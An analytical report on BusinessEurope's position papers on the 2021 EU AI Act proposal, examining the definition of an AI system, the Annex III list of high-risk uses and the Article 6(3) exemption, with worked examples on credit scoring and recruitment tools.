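# BusinessEurope's position papers on the 2021 AI Act proposal: the definition of AI and the scope of high-risk rules

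## The proposal and BusinessEurope's response

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments adopted it in 2024. They amended it in 2026 and postponed part of it, so the last of its rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. BusinessEurope, the Brussels confederation of national employers' federations, sought changes to the proposal in a position paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), and three shorter statements in 2022 and 2023. It wanted a narrower definition of AI and fewer systems in the "high-risk" class, which carries most of the duties. It also wanted lawmakers to avoid duplicating product safety law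 and to let companies show compliance through technical standards and their own checks.

BusinessEurope's members are federations, such as Medef in France and Confindustria in Italy, rather than companies. According to BusinessEurope's *What we do*, it has 42 members from 36 countries in the EU and its neighbourhood, and nearly 50 staff in Brussels. Federations from the six founding member states started it in 1958 under the French acronym UNICE. It changed its name in 2007 to make clearer that it represents private businesses of every size and sector, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

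BusinessEurope is also a recognised European "social partner", one of the organisations that represent employers and workers in EU-level talks. The Commission must consult these organisations in two stages before it proposes social legislation, according to Eurofound's *social partners*. They can also negotiate agreements with each other that take the place of EU legislation. BusinessEurope's *European social partner* presents this power as a way to get rules that companies find easier to follow. The Commission based the AI Act proposal on the treaty articles on the internal market and data protection, so these procedures did not apply and BusinessEurope had no more formal standing than any other interest group.

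### What the Commission proposed

Before drafting the proposal, the European Commission considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, one law with binding requirements only for high-risk systems, and one law with binding requirements for all AI. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Commission chose a single law centred on high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. BusinessEurope invoked this "risk-based approach" in each of its papers.

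The law would apply only to software that met its definition of an "AI system", which BusinessEurope thought too broad. The Commission sorted uses of AI into tiers. It wanted to ban some, such as social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm. High-risk systems could go on sale only after the company responsible had shown that it met a set of requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes would face few requirements beyond disclosure. Spam filters and AI-enabled video games would face none, and neither would the vast majority of AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal.

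BusinessEurope's quarrel was mostly with the high-risk tier. Article 6 of the proposal contains two routes into it.

- **The product route.** An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex II (Annex I in the adopted Act), such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. A further condition applies: the product must need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. A "safety component" is a part that performs a safety function, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Parliament's example.
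- **The list route.** A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

The product route does not make the AI in a machine high-risk if the manufacturer may lawfully assess that machine without outside help. The Commission left cars and aircraft to their own legislation, which lawmakers would later have to update with the AI requirements in mind. Under the list route in the 2021 text, a system with a listed use was automatically high-risk, and the Commission could add further uses within the listed areas.

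Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 of the proposal require the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life and to train and test it on data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The provider must write technical documentation before sale, build in automatic logging and supply clear instructions. People must be able to oversee the system and interrupt it, and its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must suit its purpose. The provider also has procedural duties. It must maintain a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment, affix a CE mark, correct faults and enter Annex III systems in a public EU database.

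The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. Organisations using such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight, where the use required it. In its key messages, BusinessEurope objected to the burden but gave no estimate of its own.

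For the machinery of compliance the Commission borrowed the EU's model of product safety law, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). EU product laws once contained detailed technical specifications, and lawmakers had to amend the law whenever technology moved on, as the industry association Orgalim recounts in its *FAQs Support document for the NLF*. A reform of the mid-1980s, the New Approach, took the specifications out of the legislation. The NLF later added clearer responsibilities and stronger enforcement, including a decision of 2008 that the European Commission describes as a template for future product laws. The model works in these steps:

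1. Parliament and Council write "essential requirements" into a law. These state what a product must achieve and leave the technical means open.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that supply the technical detail.
3. The Commission publishes the references of these "harmonised standards" in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A manufacturer that follows the standards gains a legal presumption that its product meets the matching requirements. The standards remain voluntary, as the standards body CEN stresses in *The 'New Approach'*.
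5. The manufacturer assesses the product's conformity, alone or, where the law demands it, with an independent "notified body", and affixes the CE mark.
6. National authorities check products already on the market.

For AI inside an NLF product, the product's existing assessment would also cover the AI requirements. The Commission designed a new procedure for Annex III systems on the same model, relying mainly on the provider's own checks. This was the bolder step because the NLF was developed for product safety, while Annex III systems mainly pose risks to fundamental rights.

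### The October 2021 paper

Stakeholders had already raised much of what BusinessEurope would ask for in the Commission's 2020 consultation on a White Paper, the policy document that preceded the proposal. The consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business organisations. Most stakeholders wanted a narrow and precise definition of AI, and several warned against duplication and overregulation. Business associations in particular favoured self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards, and the Commission largely adopted their position on self-assessment.

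The Commission took public feedback on the proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 replies, according to the legal publishing site JD Supra. It is unclear whether BusinessEurope sent one. Its position paper is dated 27 October 2021, almost twelve weeks after the deadline. Governments' written comments on Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes, which include the definition and the high-risk rules, had been due on 26 October, a deadline recorded on Denmark's reply in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The paper thus appeared just as the Council was collecting views on the provisions that BusinessEurope most wanted to change, though the timing may be a coincidence.

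This account of the paper is based on the nine key messages that BusinessEurope published with it. Each is a sentence or two long, and they make requests but give few reasons. BusinessEurope welcomed the risk-based approach and shared the aim of AI that is safe, lawful and in line with fundamental rights. It did not ask the Commission to start again. Its general concern was that the administrative burden could discourage investment in AI and, in the long term, hurt the EU's competitiveness.

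There is some tension between BusinessEurope's welcome and its requests. It wanted the Act to regulate high-risk applications only "in areas where a clear regulatory gap has been demonstrated". Taken strictly, this would require lawmakers to check each sector for gaps in existing law, which is close to the sectoral option the Commission had rejected. The Commission believed its proposal already met such a test, calling the high-risk requirements strictly necessary to address risks that other laws did not cover. Both sides therefore accepted that new rules are justified only where existing law leaves a gap, but they differed on how rigorously the Commission had to prove one before regulating.

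BusinessEurope also wanted obligations to fall on whichever actors in the AI value chain (developers, suppliers and users) could fulfil them. It asked for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing new systems, to be mandatory instead of voluntary and to stay genuinely experimental.

The fullest explanation of the reasoning behind requests of this kind is in *European AI Act* (2021), which BusinessEurope's Irish member, Ibec, published in November 2021. Ibec describes itself as Ireland's largest lobby group and says its members employ 70 per cent of the country's private-sector workforce. BusinessEurope's *Members* listed Ibec in January 2021, and BusinessEurope's *Ibec* page still gives it as the member for Ireland. Several of the paper's key messages match BusinessEurope's almost word for word. The sentence about a "clear regulatory gap" and the demand that obligations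 go "to the actors that can ensure compliance" are identical.

Ibec then went into much more detail, making 36 numbered recommendations, most of them tied to particular articles. On the value chain, it gave the example of an open programming interface for detecting deepfakes. If a police force adopted it, the developer might face obligations for a high-risk use it neither planned nor controls. Ibec also said that member states should be obliged to set up sandboxes, and objected that the proposed fines exceeded those under the EU's data protection law. The shared wording suggests a common draft, or that Ibec worked from the confederation's text. But Ibec's arguments can't be attributed to BusinessEurope on that basis, because a national federation is free to add points that the other members never agreed to.

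### The later statements

On 6 December 2022, telecommunications ministers were due to settle the Council's "general approach", its position for negotiations with Parliament. In a statement of 30 November aimed at these ministers, BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council's work on the definition and on high-risk classification, and urged it to defend the new definition against Parliament. BusinessEurope still found the high-risk categories too wide, and it sounded more worried than in 2021, saying it was "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit the uptake of AI in Europe.

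The Council wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, which was missing from the Commission's draft. These systems can serve many ends, and other companies build them into their own products. BusinessEurope argued that regulating them contradicted the Act's approach of attaching duties to risky uses, and that Europe would lose access to high-risk applications built on such systems. It called for an impact assessment first. But BusinessEurope also held that duties should go to those able to fulfil them, and by that principle some belong with the model's developer. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for example, may be unable to document the model or test its data. BusinessEurope partly conceded this by asking for a fair division of responsibilities and information along the supply chain.

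The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, a BusinessEurope member, presented the statement on its website the next day in *BusinessEurope Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach* (2022). It added that it had sent an open letter to members of the Czech government asking for more time to discuss the proposal in the Council.

Parliament's lead negotiators were drafting a compromise text when BusinessEurope and 13 other organisations published the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* on 23 February 2023. The other signatories included the car makers' association ACEA, the software alliance BSA, Insurance Europe and MedTech Europe. The statement asked Parliament to take more time. It repeated earlier requests on the definition, Annex III and overlap with existing law, and added that companies should be free to divide responsibilities by contract. The signatories also presented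 themselves as defenders of the Commission's original risk-based intent, from which they feared Parliament would depart. BusinessEurope had pressed for changes to the Commission's text in 2021, but by 2023 the likely alternatives seemed worse to it.

BusinessEurope addressed its last statement, *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023), to Parliament and the Council on 29 November, as their negotiations neared an end. The statement is mainly about general-purpose AI and large "foundation" models. BusinessEurope complained that proposals on these had emerged abruptly and with little consultation, and wanted the two institutions to agree on what they were regulating before deciding how to regulate it. It also feared that the revision of EU product liability law, under negotiation at the same time, would expose AI developers to litigation and cancel out any benefit the Act had for innovation.

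BusinessEurope's language on product safety law had become more critical. In 2021 it had welcomed harmonised standards and internal checks, both features of the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Now it wrote that "bolting 'AI' to the framework of product safety" had caused several problems, though it did not ask for a different framework. It also did not speak for all its members this time. According to a footnote, Confindustria, the Italian federation, had found no common position among its own members on the issues in the paper.

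## The definition of AI

Most of the AI Act applies only to what it defines as an "AI system". In October 2021 BusinessEurope called the Commission's proposed definition "too broad", but did not name in its key messages any software that the definition should have left out.

### Article 3(1) and the list of techniques

Article 3(1) of the proposal defines an AI system as software that is developed with at least one of the techniques in Annex I and can serve human-defined objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that affect its surroundings.

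The condition about outputs excludes very little. A spreadsheet that projects next month's sales makes a prediction for a purpose that a person chose. Separating AI from other software was therefore mainly the job of Annex I, in which the European Commission listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists have supplied
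- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising an estimate as new data arrive), and search and optimisation methods

The statistical group of techniques made the definition this wide. Software needed to use only one of them, and a route planner searches for the shortest path, a factory's scheduling program optimises, and a spreadsheet's trend line is a statistical method. Autonomy, the ability to work without human involvement, was not a condition. The Commission mentioned it only in recital 6, part of the explanatory preamble, where it wrote that AI systems can operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

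The European Commission wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and added the list of techniques in Annex I to give companies legal certainty. These aims conflict, because a list of techniques is not neutral and soon becomes outdated. Article 4 would have let the Commission keep the list up to date, provided that any additions resembled techniques already listed. The Commission would have done this by "delegated act", a measure that it adopts itself under powers granted in a law.

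Ibec objected that delegated acts are for the "non-essential elements" of a law, whereas the definition is fundamental to this one. It wanted any change to go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The worry was reasonable, because a longer list could have brought more companies under the bans and the high-risk duties without a new law. The objection no longer applied once lawmakers dropped the list from the final Act.

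### The definition BusinessEurope preferred

BusinessEurope asked lawmakers to use the definition of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the Commission appointed in 2018. It said this definition focuses on systems that "display intelligent behaviour and take actions with some degree of autonomy". Ibec made the same request and quoted a full sentence from the definition, in which such systems analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals.

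That sentence comes from the European Commission's April 2018 policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, not from the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *A definition of AI* (2018) quotes it as a starting point and then proposes a longer replacement. In the group's version, AI systems are designed by humans and pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment, interpreting data, reasoning and deciding on the best action. This version does not use the words "intelligent behaviour" or "autonomy". The group thought intelligence was a "vague concept" and preferred rationality, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal.

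BusinessEurope's request could therefore refer to either the expert group's definition or the Commission's 2018 sentence, and the two would have had different results. The expert group's definition goes on to list the field's techniques, including search and optimisation, which were in the part of Annex I that made it so wide. The group's final version, of April 2019, adds that AI systems can use symbolic rules instead of a learned model. If lawmakers had copied this text, they would have kept much of what Ibec complained about. BusinessEurope more likely wanted the Commission's sentence, whose wording it echoed.

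The definition Ibec quoted would have made an awkward legal test, because a company could not use it to tell whether its software behaves intelligently. The European Commission text box containing the definition also listed blocking email spam among everyday uses of AI. Spam filters are a standard case of "simple supervised machine learning", in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Ibec wanted to exclude such systems, but the definition does not clearly do so.

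### The turn to the OECD

By November 2022 BusinessEurope had changed its benchmark to the OECD's work. It praised the Council's draft definition because the reference to autonomy "helps align with the work done at the OECD level". The Council had kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped the statistical group. The *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of February 2023 called for a definition that is "in line with OECD work, and does not include non-AI tools".

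The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The Commission's definition clearly borrowed from it. Both texts contain the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and list predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and the Commission added "content" as a further output. The Commission's two main changes were to require a technique from Annex I and to move autonomy into the preamble, and its dispute with business was about both.

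| Text | Limit on techniques | Autonomy | Objectives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 proposal | At least one technique from Annex I | In the preamble only | Human-defined | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 | None, but names machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics as parts of the field | Not mentioned | A complex goal | The best action |
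| OECD, 2019 | None | "Varying levels" | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, as revised in 2023 | None, but the system must infer how to generate outputs | Levels vary between systems | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| AI Act, 2024 | None, but the system must infer how to generate outputs | "Varying levels", as a condition | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

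Aligning the definition with the OECD's would not in itself have narrowed it. The OECD's 2019 text has no list of techniques, so it covers at least as much software as the proposal did, and its phrase "varying levels" of autonomy sets no clear minimum. The text also does not help to identify "non-AI tools". *What is AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a continuum of features with "no clear red line" between AI and other systems.

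Companies that sell in many countries gain from having one definition everywhere. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), calls compatibility with the definitions of bodies such as the OECD "paramount" for them. But BDI also wanted a narrower definition. It proposed covering only systems with "learning capability" and preferred the Council's "elements" of autonomy to "levels".

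The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI. Under the revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". EU lawmakers adopted this wording almost entirely, and Recital 12 of the EU AI Act lists close alignment with international organisations as an aim. The recital also excludes systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically.

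Business groups thus got autonomy into the definition, but this requirement excludes few systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary condition that a system can meet even if a person types in every input, as long as the system generates the output by itself. Whether a system counts as AI now depends mostly on whether it infers.

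### A credit scorecard under each definition

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. It could use logistic regression, a common statistical method for building a credit scorecard. A program takes records of past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and finds the weights that fit them best. With invented weights, the result might be:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

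The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). An applicant with two missed payments and five years in the job has log-odds of −1.9, which corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of default. The bank turns the weights into points and refuses applicants whose risk is too high.

Another bank might have a credit officer write the rules by hand, such as "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments". A third might use the same loan records to train a neural network with many layers of weights.

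Under the 2021 proposal, the scorecard and the neural network are both AI. The scorecard qualifies as both supervised learning and a statistical approach. The handwritten rules are AI if they amount to an "expert system", which is doubtful for a few lines of code. The OECD's 2019 definition arguably covers all three, since each serves an objective that people set and produces a prediction or a decision.

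The Commission's 2018 definition gives stranger results. If the test is whether a system acts with some autonomy, the neural network might not count as AI when it only passes a score to a loan officer. The handwritten rules might count when they refuse applicants automatically, unless the phrase "intelligent behaviour" excludes them. The autonomy test depends on how the bank uses a system, and little on its complexity. Ibec seems to have wanted this, as it asked lawmakers to focus on systems that "take actual decisions".

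The neural network is clearly an AI system under the adopted Act, because it derives a model from data. The scorecard is a harder case. The Commission published draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act*, 2025) and a formal version on 29 July. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in a paragraph on systems that fall outside the definition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded logistic regression at the request of the financial sector, "most notably banks".

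However, the paragraph may not cover scorecards. It concerns systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and its examples include weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression is excluded only in that setting. The Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a computation more efficient from adjustments to a system's decision-making model. According to ICCL, regression used to make decisions about people involves the second kind and stays within the Act.

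ICCL's reading seems better. The European Commission gives fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, and a scorecard learns from labelled loans in the same way. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is also weak. It suggests that a system may be doing mere "basic data processing" if people have used it for many years, but a method's age reveals little about whether it infers. The Commission kept this reasoning in the July version even though ICCL had called it "bizarre" in February.

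The Act's definition of AI makes adaptiveness optional and has no exception for transparent models. There is still a case for treating scorecards less strictly, because people choose the variables, anyone with access can read the weights, and the model does not change by itself in use.

Recital 12 appears to exclude systems based on rules written by people, yet the European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, and these also rely on knowledge that human specialists encoded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary on the draft, found that the Commission had "replicated and magnified" the recital's contradictions. The definition probably covers a large set of rules with a program that combines them to reach new conclusions, but probably not a few fixed thresholds for refusing loans. The guidelines are not binding, and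 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle either case.

### The case for a narrow definition and the case for a broad one

Ibec gave the fullest argument for narrowing the definition. It feared that the proposal would cover most current software that uses statistics or encoded knowledge for conventional data analysis, even where this has little effect on individuals. Its examples were the models banks use to manage their assets and liabilities, the scoring of companies, and industrial uses. Firms would have to examine software that nobody had thought of as AI, and might still be unsure whether the definition covered it.

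Other business groups had similar concerns. DOT Europe (2021), which represents online and technology companies, wanted the definition to exclude "purely statistical or linear programming systems". Linear programming is a way of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Since the Act's adoption, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) has proposed separate definitions for different levels of autonomy, from "truly learning" systems down to classical algorithms.

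But software did not face heavy duties just because it met the definition. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the Commission's approach as a hybrid of a broad definition and defined categories and uses. Annex III covered the credit scoring of natural persons, so a model that scored only companies would not have been high-risk on that ground. For Ibec's banking examples, the main burden would have been the work of checking. That burden would have been greater for a firm with hundreds of old programs, but still much smaller than the burden of meeting the high-risk requirements.

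A narrower definition would have made the most difference to simple systems with sensitive uses, which is also where the case for a broad definition is strongest. Being wrongly refused by a bank harms an applicant just as much whether the bank used regression or a neural network. ICCL makes a similar point about public benefits, where the Act's high-risk rules are meant to cover eligibility decisions.

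A definition based on technique could also encourage companies to avoid the Act. A lender could replace its neural network with a scorecard, or describe an old method as ordinary statistics, and keep making the same decisions without meeting the Act's requirements on data and human oversight. Switching to a scorecard might have some benefit, because it is easier to explain to a rejected applicant, but it would not correct biased loan records, which can distort the weights of either model.

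## The list of high-risk uses

The proposal applied the high-risk rules to stand-alone AI software if Annex III listed its use. BusinessEurope accepted that some of the listed uses need specific rules, but objected to treating every system with a listed use alike.

### Annex III in the 2021 proposal

The list in the proposal covered eight areas and named 21 uses within them:

1. **Biometrics:** identifying people at a distance
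2. **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
3. **Education:** deciding on admissions and assessing students
4. **Employment:** recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring
5. **Essential services:** public benefits, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services
6. **Law enforcement:** seven uses, such as estimating the risk that a person will reoffend
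7. **Migration and border control:** four uses, such as helping officials examine visa applications
8. **Justice:** helping judges research and apply the law

Eleven of the 21 uses are for police and border authorities, so they would affect companies mainly as suppliers. The employment and credit scoring uses would affect private businesses much more directly.

Article 6(2) classified a system as high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, and working in a listed area was not enough. A program that draws up a school's timetable, for example, is used in education but would not qualify, because it neither admits nor assesses anyone. A system with a listed use was high-risk regardless of how much weight people gave to its output.

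Article 7 let the European Commission add uses to the list by delegated act, but only if they posed a risk at least equal in severity and probability to that of the uses already listed. The Commission had to consider eight factors, including any harm already caused, whether people could realistically opt out, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. It could not add to the eight existing areas or remove a use from the list.

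The proposal therefore did contain criteria for high risk, and according to recital 32 the Commission had used the same ones to draw up the original list. But the criteria applied to whole categories of use, so a company could not use them to show that its own product was harmless.

### What BusinessEurope and Ibec wanted changed

In October 2021 BusinessEurope recommended adjusting the scope of Annex III "based on objective and clear criteria". It also wanted lawmakers to distinguish between applications by "the actual risk they pose" to fundamental rights, health and safety. In its key messages, it neither proposed a criterion nor named a use to delete. Lawmakers could have met the request by shortening the list or by adding a test for individual systems, and BusinessEurope later supported both.

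Ibec was more specific. It argued that risk may depend on context and on "whether the AI system takes the final decision", and gave three examples of where Annex III went too far:

- The entry on critical infrastructure could unintentionally include AI-supported office software.
- The entry on employment would hold back personnel tools that could raise productivity and promote diversity. If lawmakers were worried about particular processes, such as recruitment and termination, they should list only those.
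- The entry on credit scoring could slow down small loans and weaken competition from smaller firms that offer financial services as a sideline.

The first example is weak because the proposal covered only *safety components* of critical infrastructure, which a water company's office software is not. The third leaves out an exception for small providers that put a credit-scoring system into service for their own use, although this exception would not have helped a small lender that bought its system from someone else. Ibec had a better case on employment, where the proposal listed "task allocation" without qualification. A program that assigns delivery rounds by distance would have been high-risk, as would one that assigns them by judging each driver's character.

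Ibec also wanted clearer triggers for adding uses to the list under Article 7, and a role for industry and member states in any update. It suggested renewing the mandate of the High-Level Expert Group on AI for this purpose.

### The negotiation over an exemption

The Council's 2022 text introduced an exemption from high-risk status for listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action concerned and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The Commission would later specify what this meant in an implementing act, a measure it adopts to ensure that a law is applied uniformly.

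In November 2022, BusinessEurope congratulated the Council on seeking to avoid "blanket classification", but objected to the implementing act because companies would have to wait for it to know which systems were high-risk, and might postpone investment. BusinessEurope wanted "an unequivocal way of identifying high-risk usage" in the law itself. This was hard to combine with its wish for distinctions by actual risk. An automatic list is fairly unequivocal, but every exemption that depends on a system's effects adds a judgement that companies and authorities can dispute.

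The *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of February 2023 asked Parliament to include "only use-cases that are truly high-risk" in Annex III, but did not explain how to recognise them. Parliament's position of June 2023 partly accommodated business by treating a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

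Both institutions now wanted some form of exemption, and civil society groups tried to stop it. On 7 September 2023, 118 organisations, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for a return to the Commission's original rule (BEUC, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). Their *Joint statement*, published by Access Now, blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change. They objected mainly that companies subject to the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". They also expected national authorities to have too few staff to check these decisions, which would put responsible developers at a disadvantage to unscrupulous ones.

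A note from the Council of the EU (2023), prepared for talks on 2 and 3 October, proposed that listed systems be high-risk by default unless they "exceptionally" posed no significant risk. Parliament's legal office then criticised the exemptions, as Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reported, but the criticism had less formal standing than press reports implied. Schmalenberger (2023) requested the document and, in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, reported Parliament's reply that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" dated 13 October. Parliament's lead negotiators largely kept the exemptions in their next draft, which also kept systems that profile people in the high-risk class and let authorities fine providers for misclassification.

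### Article 6(3) of the adopted Act

Under the adopted Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exception applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. The recitals in the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March 2024 give examples of each condition.

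| The system is intended to... | Example from the recitals |
|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Turning unstructured data into structured data, or finding duplicate applications |
| improve the result of a human activity already completed | Improving the language of a finished document |
| detect patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading pattern |
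| perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating documents, or indexing and searching files |

A provider that wants to use the exemption has to work through these steps:

1. It checks whether the system profiles people. If so, the system is always high-risk, whatever conditions it meets. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their performance at work or their financial situation.
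2. If the system does no profiling, the provider identifies which of the four conditions it meets.
3. The provider documents this assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and gives the document to national authorities on request.
4. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.

The rule on profiling greatly narrows the exemption, because many of the listed uses consist of evaluating people. A credit scorecard predicts whether a person will repay, so it is profiling even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Lawmakers also deleted the proposal's exception for small providers of credit scoring, so the adopted Act is stricter on this point than the text Ibec complained about.

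The list grew to 25 uses. Lawmakers added the pricing of life and health insurance, for example, and systems intended to influence elections. But they narrowed the entry on task allocation to allocation based on individual behaviour or on personal traits or characteristics, which is close to the distinction that was missing in 2021.

The Commission can now remove uses as well as add or modify them. It can also change the four conditions by delegated act, but only on "concrete and reliable evidence" and without lowering the overall level of protection.

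### Two recruitment tools compared

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job. It could buy a tool that scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants, so that a recruiter reads only the top 20. Or it could buy a tool that uses a language model to copy every CV into the same template, with education, past jobs and languages in fixed places. The second tool gives no scores, and the recruiter reads all 200.

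Under the 2021 proposal, the ranking tool was clearly high-risk, because Annex III listed "screening or filtering applications". The formatting tool probably was too, because the entry covered systems intended for "recruitment or selection" and the tasks it listed were only examples. If so, its provider would have had to meet the same documentation, logging and human oversight requirements as the ranking tool's provider.

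The ranking tool is high-risk under the adopted Act, even if its provider argues that it only prepares the recruiter's decision. The tool materially influences the outcome because its score determines that nobody reads 180 of the applications. The score also evaluates how well each person is likely to do the job, which is profiling, so the tool would be high-risk even if the recruiter promised to read every CV. Ibec's question about who takes the final decision would be a poor guide here, because a person chooses whom to hire only after the tool has ruled out nine in ten applicants.

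The formatting tool should qualify for the exemption. It turns unstructured text into structured data, which the recitals give as an example of a narrow procedural task, and it rearranges the applicants' statements without evaluating them. Its provider would have to record this reasoning and register the tool.

Adding a label such as "strong match", or an estimate of each applicant's potential, would make the tool high-risk because it would then be evaluating people. Even without such a feature, the tool might leave out foreign qualifications that it does not recognise, and some applicants could miss out on an interview as a result. The high-risk rules would not oblige the provider to test for this, although EU law on discrimination and data protection would still apply.

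### Should providers judge their own exemption?

The civil society groups were right that the provider makes the first decision. But this was partly true of the Commission's draft too, because a provider would have had to decide whether its system's purpose matched an entry in Annex III. The exemption adds a second, more open question about the system's influence on decisions, and the provider has a financial interest in the answer.

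Lawmakers responded with the profiling rule, the written assessment and the public register. Under Article 80, an authority that has reason to doubt a classification can also evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements faces a fine. Providers therefore have less freedom to decide their own classification than the groups feared.

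However, these checks mostly come after the system is on the market. Parliament's 2023 version would have brought each claimed exemption to an authority's attention. Under the adopted Act, the authority has to find the doubtful cases itself, and the groups' concern about staffing applies especially to this work. The register helps because authorities, journalists and rejected applicants can use it to look for such cases.

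### Guidelines and registration in late 2026

The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest version. The Commission acknowledges that the final version, like the guidelines on the definition of AI, will not be binding.

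BusinessEurope's 2022 warning about waiting for secondary rules has partly come true. The four conditions are in the Act itself, which is an improvement on the Council's plan, but companies with borderline products are still waiting for settled examples. They have more time, because the rules for Annex III systems now apply only from 2 December 2027.

In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law amending the Act, the Commission wanted to delete the registration duty for exempted systems. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* noted that the Commission expected this to save an average of only €100. Parliament and the Council refused. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and keeps the duty, but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system is exempt or list the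 countries where it is available.

The *Open Letter* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had objected to both omissions during the negotiations, calling the information "readily-available". The objection to omitting the reasons is convincing, because the provider must still write its assessment and could easily copy a summary from it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* welcomed the decision to keep the register but warned that outsiders would find it harder to tell whether providers classify their systems correctly. In the CV formatter example, a rejected applicant could learn from the database that the provider relies on the condition about narrow procedural tasks, but would have to persuade an authority to ask for the assessment to find out why.

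## Product safety law, standards and self-assessment

The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to the uses in Annex III. Article 6(1) determines when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. BusinessEurope objected to that rule on the grounds that other EU laws might already deal with the danger.

### When AI in a product is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the proposal classed an AI system as high-risk if it met two conditions. The system had to be a product covered by a law listed in Annex II, or a safety component of such a product, and that law had to require a third party to assess the product.

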